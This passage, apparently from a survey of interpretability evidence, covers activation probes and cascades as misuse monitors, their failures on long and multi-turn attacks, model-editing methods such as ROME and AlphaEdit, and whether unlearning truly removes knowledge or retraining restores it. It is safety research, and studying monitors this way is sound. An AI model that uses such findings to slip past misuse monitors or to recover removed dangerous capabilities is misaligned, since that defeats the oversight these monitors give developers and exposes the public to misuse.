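Anthropic's comparison of probes and classifiers truncated every exchange at 20,000 tokens. Google's experience suggests that this limit matters. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on attacks placed before, after or between copies of large code repositories. The matching harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

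| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weight for each token) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe (highest ten-token window) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with long prompts in its training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
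| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The attention probe performed nearly as well as the selected probe on short prompts, but it missed seven in eight long attacks. A developer who tested only short prompts would have deployed it without knowing this.

When Kramár and colleagues replaced an attention probe's weighted average with a maximum, the probe missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts. This helps explain the failure, since the signal was apparently still present at individual tokens and averaging had diluted it. They found this by testing designs on long prompts, not by studying what the signal does inside Gemini. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

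The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and turn malicious over several messages. But text classifiers also do worse when inputs change. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper model, missed 55% of the long attacks.

The selected probe would work poorly on its own because it flagged 0.7% of short harmless coding prompts. If 100 in every million prompts were attacks, it would raise about 7,000 false alarms while catching 91 attacks. Google's solution, like Anthropic's, is a cascade. The system uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends the 8% or so in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide enough that the ranking could change.

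Both companies chose their probes by error rates. Neither needed to show that the probe's direction influences what the model does.

### Other changes in the inputs

Long prompts are one example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in testing and those in use. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tested probes that estimate whether a model's answer is right, and found that they performed clearly worse on new datasets, especially ones with a different kind of task. It concludes that a good score on familiar data isn't enough evidence that a probe will be useful in deployment.

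The drop is not inevitable. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained a probe to detect when a model mixes up which facts in its prompt belong together, then froze the probe and changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material. After each change, the probe still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models. After two changes at once, it did so in five of the six.

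Representing activations differently sometimes helps. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples. The method raised a probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 when the probe moved from one set of mathematics problems to another. It made almost no difference on datasets of harmful content (0.779, against 0.783 for ordinary probes).

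Replacing the model is also a shift, because the probe's weights were fitted to one model's activations. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) notes that probes normally need retraining after an upgrade, and examines how to transfer them without new labels. The simplest probes, which use the difference between the two classes' average activations, transferred best. A signal can also weaken when a model or its users adapt to it.

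So the third premise is the weak one. A test on varied traffic can support it for the kinds of change the developers anticipated, but the concern is about changes they didn't anticipate.

### Would causal evidence predict which correlations last?

Joshi and colleagues argue that causal analysis can specify when success on a measurable proxy should carry over to new conditions. For example, if every attack in a probe's training set names a hacking tool, the probe might learn to detect tool names and miss an attacker who describes the same goal in plain words. If researchers instead found a direction that the model uses to decide whether a request is harmful, they would have some reason to expect that direction to respond to the plainly worded request too.

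This argument is strong, but it requires more than a successful ablation. In the earlier backdoor example, ablating component A or G reduced insecure code, but an alarm on A missed every French trigger, and most alarms on G were false. To guarantee recall, a researcher would have to show that the behavior can't happen through another mechanism, which is close to a claim of completeness. That evidence still wouldn't limit false alarms.

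The direct way to address the tool-name problem is to test the probe on attacks that mention no tools. Causal evidence would be most valuable when nobody has thought of the right test or the data for it don't exist, but only a few experiments bear on whether it helps in those cases.

#### Probes on interpretable features

Several teams have tried building probes from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They hope that a probe based on a few meaningful concepts will generalize better than one based on a single direction, which may have picked up spurious correlations in the training data.

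*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared sparse-autoencoder probes with plain probes across 113 classification datasets. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes to a set of standard methods did not improve average performance. On eight datasets with shifted test inputs, such as translated text or altered names, the sparse-autoencoder probes generally did worse than the plain ones.

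In one task, the best feature for detecting the phrase "living room" had the automatic description "mentions of living rooms". Its AUROC was 0.99 in English but 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, where the feature did not respond to the phrase at all. The feature was tied to the English wording, although its label suggested that it represented the concept.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse-autoencoder probes also did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. This result contributed to their team's decision to give sparse-autoencoder research lower priority. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found more mixed results for probes that detect whether a question is answerable. Plain probes did better on familiar data, but the performance of both kinds varied a lot on new datasets.

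The main counterexample is *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. It describes probes that find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese company. The training data were entirely synthetic for privacy reasons. On real messages, the feature-based probes found more of the personal data than plain probes did, and Rakuten deployed them. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including an unusually large shift between the training data and real messages, a smaller dictionary of features and the Japanese text. A small language model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better, depending on how strictly one counts a match.

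These comparisons are less informative about causal evidence than they may seem, because a feature can be readable without affecting the behavior in question. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the DeepMind results test a different idea, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He also would not count a linear probe as an interpretability method when people use it only as a classifier and ignore its direction. On that view, the probes deployed at Google and Anthropic are successes for machine learning on activations and owe little to an understanding of mechanisms.

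#### Probes at causally tested locations

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran a much more direct test, in which they tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly. For each of five tasks, including the name task, they took a proposed algorithm and searched the model for the place that held the algorithm's key intermediate value. They used activation patching to check that the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. They then trained the same kind of probe at that place and at the prompt's last token, a common default.

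On familiar prompts, the two locations gave nearly the same AUROC in four of the five tasks. Huang and colleagues then changed things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency symbol or the language of the names:

| Task and change | AUROC, last token | AUROC, causal location |
|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Is a price within a range? Typos | 0.84 | 0.86 |
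| Name task, names in another language | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Name task, reworded templates | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Facts about entities, another language | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Facts about entities, different examples in the prompt | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Multiple choice, new option symbols | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Instruction not to discuss Harry Potter, longer prompts | 0.83 | 0.83 |
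| Instruction not to discuss Harry Potter, reworded prompts | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The causal location was better under six changes and tied under four, averaging 0.78 against 0.71. For the price and entity tasks, ordinary testing on familiar prompts could not have shown which location was better. This is good evidence for Joshi and colleagues' view that causal knowledge can help predict which correlations will last.

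A second method relied more heavily on the mechanism. Huang and colleagues copied the key value from a new prompt into runs on prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the outputs changed as the algorithm required. If they didn't, the model had probably not computed the value properly, so its answer to the new prompt was suspect. This method did best under eight of the ten changes, but it needs several extra model runs per prompt.

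The study is limited as evidence about misuse monitors because its method predicts errors. Those errors are failures of the mechanism that the researchers had located, whereas a request for help with a cyberattack is not a failure of any mechanism in the model. The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the results don't show how well the method would work on rare events. The gains disappeared in multiple choice and instruction following, where researchers understand the mechanism only partly and where the last token may already have been the right place to look.

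Huang and colleagues also found places in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. The model probably computes the values there easily whether or not its final answer is right. Causal effects therefore helped in choosing where to put a probe, but researchers still had to measure how well the probe worked.

### Monitoring circuits

A more ambitious monitor would track how features influence one another instead of reading a single score. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical jailbreak. As the model writes, a second model inspects the circuit behind each word. If it detects that features for explosives are activating features for a chemical ingredient, and that these are affecting the text, it pauses the reply and alerts a human. Barez and colleagues also list obstacles, including deciding which of millions of features to watch and avoiding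 false alarms when legitimate reasoning looks suspicious. Descriptions of circuit monitoring for misuse still rely mainly on hypothetical examples like this one.

A working version exists for a different purpose, finding mistakes in a model's written reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) draws a graph of the influences behind each step of Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning, much as Circuit Tracer does. It then trains a classifier on properties of the graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they connected.

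On arithmetic problems, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative and only 0.54 for a linear probe. However, it flagged 37% of the correct steps when set to catch 95% of the mistakes. In one case, the model multiplied before it had finished adding inside the brackets. Zhao and colleagues traced the mistake to an active multiplication feature. When they set that feature to zero, the model got the right answer.

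The graph signal nevertheless transferred badly. A classifier trained on the arithmetic problems scored 0.57 on school mathematics problems in ordinary language, while a simple measure based on the model's output scores reached 0.63. Training the classifier on all the tasks together raised its score to 0.71. Two successful repairs showed that some of the features behind the signal could cause mistakes, but they did not show that mistakes in another kind of problem would leave the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues think the method needs too much computation to serve as a practical verifier.

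## Evidence for model editing

When Zhao and colleagues set a multiplication feature to zero, they corrected one answer in one run. A developer who edits a model wants the change to last, so most editing methods alter the weights. A successful edit to a fact has to meet three requirements:

1. The model gives the new answer, however the user words the question.
2. Whatever follows from the new fact changes with it.
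3. Everything else stays the same.

Suppose a developer edits a model so that it answers "Paris" when asked for the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. The model should then also answer "Paris" to a paraphrase of that question, name France as the tower's country, and still place Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle.

To produce the new answer, the edit only has to be sufficient in the looser sense, with the rest of the model still running. Testing the model on paraphrases of the prompt and consequences of the new answer shows whether the change generalizes beyond the prompt the developer used to make it. The last requirement is specificity.

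None of this depends on where the model stored the old fact. But the best-known editing methods began with a search for that location, on the reasonable assumption that it would be the right place to edit.

### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) called their search causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It uses the same kind of denoising as the password example. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject, then restored one saved activation at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

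Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

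To edit such a fact, they treated the MLP as a key-value memory. An MLP has two weight matrices. The first produces a list of neuron activations, which serves as a key *k* that identifies the subject. The second, *W*, turns the key into a value *Wk*, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Changing a fact then means changing *W* so that one key returns a different value. ROME does this in three steps:

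1. To get the key, run the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the neuron activations at the last token.
2. To get the new value, search for a vector *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Replace *W* with a new matrix *W′*:

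*W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*

The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is why the method is called rank-one. *C* records which key directions are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse steers the change away from them. Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the edited layer returns the new value. For another subject with key *q*, the MLP's output changes by:

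*(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*

Suppose for simplicity that *C* is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1. A subject whose key is at right angles to the Space Needle's is unaffected, while one whose key has a dot product of 0.6 with it receives 60% of the change. Side effects should therefore be worst for subjects that the model represents similarly to the Space Needle.

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to test for this. Each entry has a false fact to insert, paraphrases of the prompt, and prompts about neighboring subjects for which the original answer is true. The scores below are for GPT-2 XL with one edit at a time, and show the share of prompts on which the model assigns a higher probability to the desired answer than to the alternative.

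| Method | New answer, original prompt | New answer, paraphrase | Old answer kept for neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning also damaged the model's output about similar subjects, and limiting the weight changes stopped the edit from generalizing. ROME mostly avoided both problems. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it didn't describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. However, volunteers found ROME's text a little less fluent than text from the limited fine-tuning.

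### Protecting the rest of the model

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its side effects accumulate over repeated edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a series of edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With more edits, the scores for neighboring facts fell steadily and the model lost some of the earlier edits.

MEMIT, which several of ROME's authors introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts thousands of facts together. As *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, it distributes a single calculated change over several MLP layers. In simplified form, it looks for the weight change *Δ* that minimizes:

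*‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²*

*K₁* and *V₁* hold the keys and new values of the facts to insert, and *K₀* holds the keys of the facts to preserve. Because MEMIT minimizes the sum of the errors on the new and old facts, its edits can do some damage to old facts if that improves the fit to the new ones.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes the compromise by requiring *ΔK₀* to be zero. It estimates *K₀* from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and projects the update onto the null space of *K₀*, the set of directions that none of those keys use. The paper proves that this leaves the layer's output for the preserved keys unchanged.

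The proof covers only those keys. Suppose the keys to preserve all point along (1, 0) and the new fact's key is (0.6, 0.8). The update can use only the second coordinate, so its weight there has to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the change intended for the new fact. The preserved facts don't change, but a fact outside the sample with key (0, 1) receives 125% of the intended change. The null space is also approximate, because few directions are completely unused in practice and Fang and colleagues treat those with very little use as empty.

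The AlphaEdit paper reports results on CounterFact after 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit produced the new answer for 98.9% of the original prompts and 94.2% of the paraphrases, but the score for neighboring subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. ROME scored 64%, 61% and 49% respectively, close to the 50% expected from choosing randomly between the two answers, and MEMIT did little better.

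CrispEdit protects the model's performance instead of its keys. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, measure how sharply the loss on a sample of ordinary text rises when the weights move in each direction. For a small weight change *d*:

*increase in loss ≈ ½ dᵀGd*

Here *G* is a matrix describing the curvature of the loss. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in a direction with curvature 100, but by only 0.00005 in a direction with curvature 0.01. CrispEdit fine-tunes the model on the new facts but removes the part of each update that points in high-curvature directions. Ikram and colleagues prove that, within a single layer, a curvature constraint allows every direction that AlphaEdit's constraint allows, and possibly many more.

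They also used a harder test. Earlier studies often checked only the probabilities of given answers, or supplied the model with part of the right answer. Ikram and colleagues had the edited model write its own reply, which a second model then judged. These are their results after 3,000 CounterFact edits to the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B:

| Method | New answer | New answer, paraphrase | New answer, no question-answering context | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
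|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 57.0% | 50.5% | 47.4% | 37.5% |
| CrispEdit, all edits together | 79.4% | 55.9% | 38.4% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| CrispEdit, edits in sequence | 66.5% | 43.8% | 39.1% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

MEMIT made the model unusable, and AlphaEdit halved its mathematics score. CrispEdit kept mathematics and the other tested ability almost intact, but AlphaEdit's edits held up better when the prompt wasn't in a question-and-answer format. Even the best methods succeeded on only about 60% of paraphrases, compared with the 94% that Fang and colleagues got by comparing probabilities.

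Barez and colleagues judge that AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have "largely reduced side effects". The table supports this for CrispEdit's effect on general abilities, but none of its benchmarks tests neighboring subjects, where AlphaEdit's specificity score dropped by 22 points.

AlphaEdit seems to become less reliable after several thousand edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the method's main scores and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage was also uneven across newer model families. Large numbers of edits worsened the models' refusal behavior, so a developer who only wanted to correct facts could weaken a safeguard without noticing.

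### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits generalized best at middle layers on the last subject token, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

Tracing effects and edit success can agree on average even if they are unrelated for individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares them fact by fact. If ROME works because it changes the place where the model stores a fact, edits should succeed more at layers where tracing finds a large effect for that fact.

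They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability returned when they restored five adjacent MLP layers. They then used ROME to edit the fact at each of nine layers, from the first to the last, and scored every edit:

*rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)*

In this formula, *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.99.

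In GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, which left little other variation for tracing to predict.

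Other experiments by Hase and colleagues largely answer this objection. They tried four editing methods on five tasks, which included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with the noisy prompts, a task of little practical use that they had designed to resemble tracing. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, for paraphrase and neighbor scores, and when they located facts by zeroing activations.

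The study covers simple facts in two fairly old models, and Hase and colleagues warn that larger models or other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. For the methods they tested, though, tracing a fact did not help in choosing which layer to edit.

#### Why editing works in the "wrong" place

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing identifies where the model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where an edit can override that information.

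Suppose that MLPs in layers 16 to 20 together raise the logit of "Seattle" by 5. An edit at layer 6 can still make the model answer "Paris" if it adds a vector that eventually raises the logit of "Paris" by 12. ROME optimizes its new value against the model's final output, so it can find one that outweighs the later layers without a separate measurement of their contribution. Those layers may still raise the logit of "Seattle" by 5 after the edit, which matters a great deal if the goal is to remove the fact, but not if it is to correct it.

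Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They consider this surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing can correctly locate a fact and still be useless for choosing where to edit.

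Tracing was of some use. Meng and colleagues used its average results to choose the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. But later methods don't depend on locating each fact. CrispEdit, for example, fine-tunes the same five MLP layers for every fact.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Many researchers have argued in the other direction, from successful edits to localization. They identify a component that seems responsible for a behavior, edit it, and treat the expected change in behavior as confirmation. Hase and colleagues cite a dozen such studies, including the one that introduced ROME. They argue that if localization and editing address different questions, a successful edit adds no evidence about location. ROME worked almost equally well at nearly every layer, so its success at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there.

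Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this directly, with truthfulness as the target instead of a single fact. They followed an earlier study that used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and then added a direction to those heads' outputs, which made the model's answers more truthful. The model was the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, and the questions were ones that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

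The evidence for localization looked strong at first. Wang and Veitch found that editing the probe-selected heads worked much better than applying the same kind of edit to randomly chosen heads, which they tested with 16 random sets of 16 heads.

However, the edit was crude. It added the difference between the average activations for truthful and untruthful answers, which may be very noisy in a head where a probe performs poorly. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With the trained edit, the probe-selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model, and the random heads often did just as well.

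They then reduced the edit to a single head. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five could each match the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had a high probe score. At most one of the five could be the only location of truthfulness, and probably none is.

Training an edit adds information about the desired behavior, so the result shows what the model can be made to do by changing a given location, not what that location did before the edit. This also applies to ROME, which searches for a value that produces the new answer. The experiment doesn't show that location is irrelevant, since the other 19 heads fell short and the probe-selected heads still had slightly better multiple-choice scores.

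An edit could still be evidence for localization if equally well-optimized edits failed everywhere else. Few studies have made that comparison, and Wang and Veitch show that a random control can be misleading if the researchers haven't optimized it.

### Editing by deleting features

An edit provides more evidence about a model's mechanism when researchers choose it by interpreting the model's parts than when they train it to produce the desired result. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used interpretation to choose edits to a classifier that had learned to rely on an unintended cue.

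They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Nothing in the labels could show whether the classifier should use profession or gender. Their method, called SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features, and estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy. The features with large effects form the circuit.
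2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the final classification step on the same biased data.

Marks and colleagues tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The gender column shows how well the classifier's output predicts gender, so the ideal figure is 50%.

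| Model and method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (70 million parameters), original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features deleted | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features deleted | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
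| SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

After retraining on the biased data, both classifiers scored close to those trained on balanced data, which scored 93% and 95% on profession. The retraining didn't bring the bias back.

This is better evidence of understanding than a successful ROME edit because the researchers correctly predicted, from the features' apparent meanings, how the classifier would behave on a kind of data it had never seen. Features also worked better than neurons. When the researchers used the balanced labels to select the most gender-related neurons and ablated those, Pythia's worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5% and Gemma's fell to 5.6%, because the same neurons also helped identify professions.

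It is less clear how much the human judgment contributed. The researchers deleted 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's, so deleting most of the circuit without judging each feature might have worked about as well. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it drew on all features, not just the circuit's. Removing a classifier's reliance on a signal, as SHIFT does, is also easier than inserting a new fact and having the model reason from it.

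### What should follow from an edited fact

Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects. RippleEdits, a benchmark from 2023, tests for several kinds. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling:

| Question | Right response after the edit |
|---|---|
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | The new sibling's profession |
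| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? (Prince founded it) | The new sibling |
| Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? (his full name) | The new sibling |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The last question tests specificity. Logically, a new sibling might imply a different mother, so even the benchmark depends on a judgment about which facts should stay fixed.

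An edit often doesn't carry over to its simplest consequence, the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues found that changing what follows "The Space Needle is" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so a developer has to edit each direction separately. MEMIT has the same limitation. This makes sense if the MLP looks up facts by subject, because the reversed sentence has a different subject and therefore a different key.

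Questions that combine two facts show a similar gap. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) distinguishes two cases. For example, if an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, "Where is the tower built for Seattle's 1962 World's Fair?" requires the model to identify the tower, which it could already do, and then give the new answer, "Paris". "Which country is the Space Needle in?" requires it to retrieve "Paris" and then use it to look up France.

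The second kind is much harder. On 213 such questions per model, fine-tuning and another editing method, CaKE, got only about 30% right in all three models tested. According to the paper, fine-tuning teaches the model to say the new answer but doesn't store it in a form that the next step can use. LEGIBLE, a new method based on this diagnosis, did better than the unedited models did on the same questions with their original facts. The failure therefore seems to come from how current methods write a fact, not from a limit on what a model can do with an edited one.

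Other recent results are encouraging but hard to compare. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a method that accounts for the other changed facts in a chain of reasoning. On 200 test cases in Llama 3 8B, it scored 6.3% higher than the best earlier method on two-step questions and 15.8% higher on four-step ones. The score only measures whether the model rates the new answer as more probable than the old one, so it doesn't show how often the model would give the new answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to models that don't write strictly from left to right. Its scores for logical consequences were 0.33 and 0.50, but they come from only nine and eight facts, respectively.

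Most of these tests also use facts that fit in one short sentence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies facts with several parts, which the usual edit format can't express. Safety edits would often involve such facts, since a dangerous misconception or a bad policy rarely consists of one subject and one object. Besides AlphaEdit, the paper studies fine-tuning on synthetic documents, such as articles and textbooks written as if the new fact were true.

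The evidence is strongest that an edit changes the answer to the question it targets. Single edits almost always do this, and after several thousand edits, a good method still changes most of the targeted answers when the model writes freely. There is also good evidence that a single edit leaves other facts unchanged and that editing preserves broad abilities, but much weaker evidence that neighboring facts stay the same after thousands of edits. There is least evidence that the model also updates what follows from the edited fact, which is needed to show that an edit changed what the model knows and not only what it says.

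## Evidence for capability removal

An edit can succeed while the old answer is still stored in the model. Removing a dangerous capability requires more, because an attacker needs only one way of getting the old answer out. The claim that a capability is gone has three premises:

1. The parts that the developer removed or changed supply the capability on the tested prompts.
2. No other part of the model can supply it.
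3. A modest amount of further training does not restore it.

An ablation can support the first premise, which is a claim of necessity. The second is a claim of completeness, covering every route from stored knowledge to an answer, including backup components and routes that only unusual prompts activate. The third is about what the model would do with slightly different weights, not what it computes now.

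How much retraining matters depends on who can change the weights. Outsiders can't retrain a model that runs on a company's servers if they can only send it prompts, but anyone can retrain it once the weights are public. The developer could also bring the capability back by accident in later training.

### Knowledge that a model stores but does not use

A toy model shows why examining a model's present computation isn't enough to determine what further training would restore. Each question's signal passes through a shared weight *g* and then through a separate weight that stores the answer, so the model outputs *g × u₁* for question 1 and *g × u₂* for question 2. At first *g* is 1, *u₁* is 5 and *u₂* is 3. One developer removes the answers by setting *g* to 0, and another does so by setting all three weights to 0.

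Both models now output 0 for both questions, and every activation after the input is 0 too. No probe, ablation or patch that uses only these models' own activations can tell them apart. But suppose someone trains each model on question 1 alone. A step of gradient descent changes *g* by the learning rate times the error times *u₁*. With a learning rate of 0.04:

- If only *g* was 0, it rises by 0.04 × 5 × 5 = 1. The model answers 5 to question 1 again, and also 3 to question 2, which wasn't in the training data.
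- If every weight was 0, *g* changes by 0.04 × 5 × 0 = 0, and nothing comes back. A real model would have other weights to learn with, but someone would have to teach it the second answer.

Unlearning is the removal of knowledge from a model after training. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines successful removal in a way that only the second developer achieves. The weights after unlearning should be the same as they would have been if the removed fact had been different. For example, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. In symbols, *I(U(θ), Y) = 0*, where *U(θ)* is the set of weights after unlearning, *Y* is the removed fact, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other.

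To estimate how much information unlearning leaves in the weights, Deeb and Roger choose facts that don't reveal one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the rest. If the model recalls the rest, the retraining can't have taught it those facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

*recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining*

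In Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods Deeb and Roger tested. One of these was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which disrupts some layers' activations on harmful text while keeping them steady on other text. For facts about the years in which events happened, even RMU settings strong enough to ruin the model's other abilities left most of the knowledge recoverable. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on models treated with RMU although jailbreaks still extract the knowledge, so a low probe score would have wrongly suggested that the knowledge was gone.

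The researchers checked their retraining test on a model that they knew still held the knowledge. They taught the model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the rest back up to 83%.

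The result was very different when the researchers taught the whole model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have come close to real removal. Knowledge planted by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, which is a reason for caution about any experiment that uses planted knowledge.

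A low recovery rate after retraining doesn't prove removal. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. They also found that a defense designed to resist retraining failed when they tried a wider range of training settings. The test needs separate facts, so it can't measure the removal of a general skill such as programming.

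Retraining can also make unlearning look worse than it is. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied TOFU, a popular dataset of questions about invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before the dataset existed, on some of the questions. Its accuracy on others improved significantly, although it couldn't have known the answers. The questions must share patterns that help with guessing. If someone had run this test on an unlearned model, the improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge.

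The result of a recovery test can also depend on the form of the question. Feng and colleagues found that an optimized prompt brought an unlearned model almost back to its original accuracy on multiple-choice questions when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but hardly helped when the model had to write its answer. A convincing recovery test therefore needs several kinds of question. It also needs a comparison model that never had the knowledge and gets the same retraining.

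### Lookup and readout

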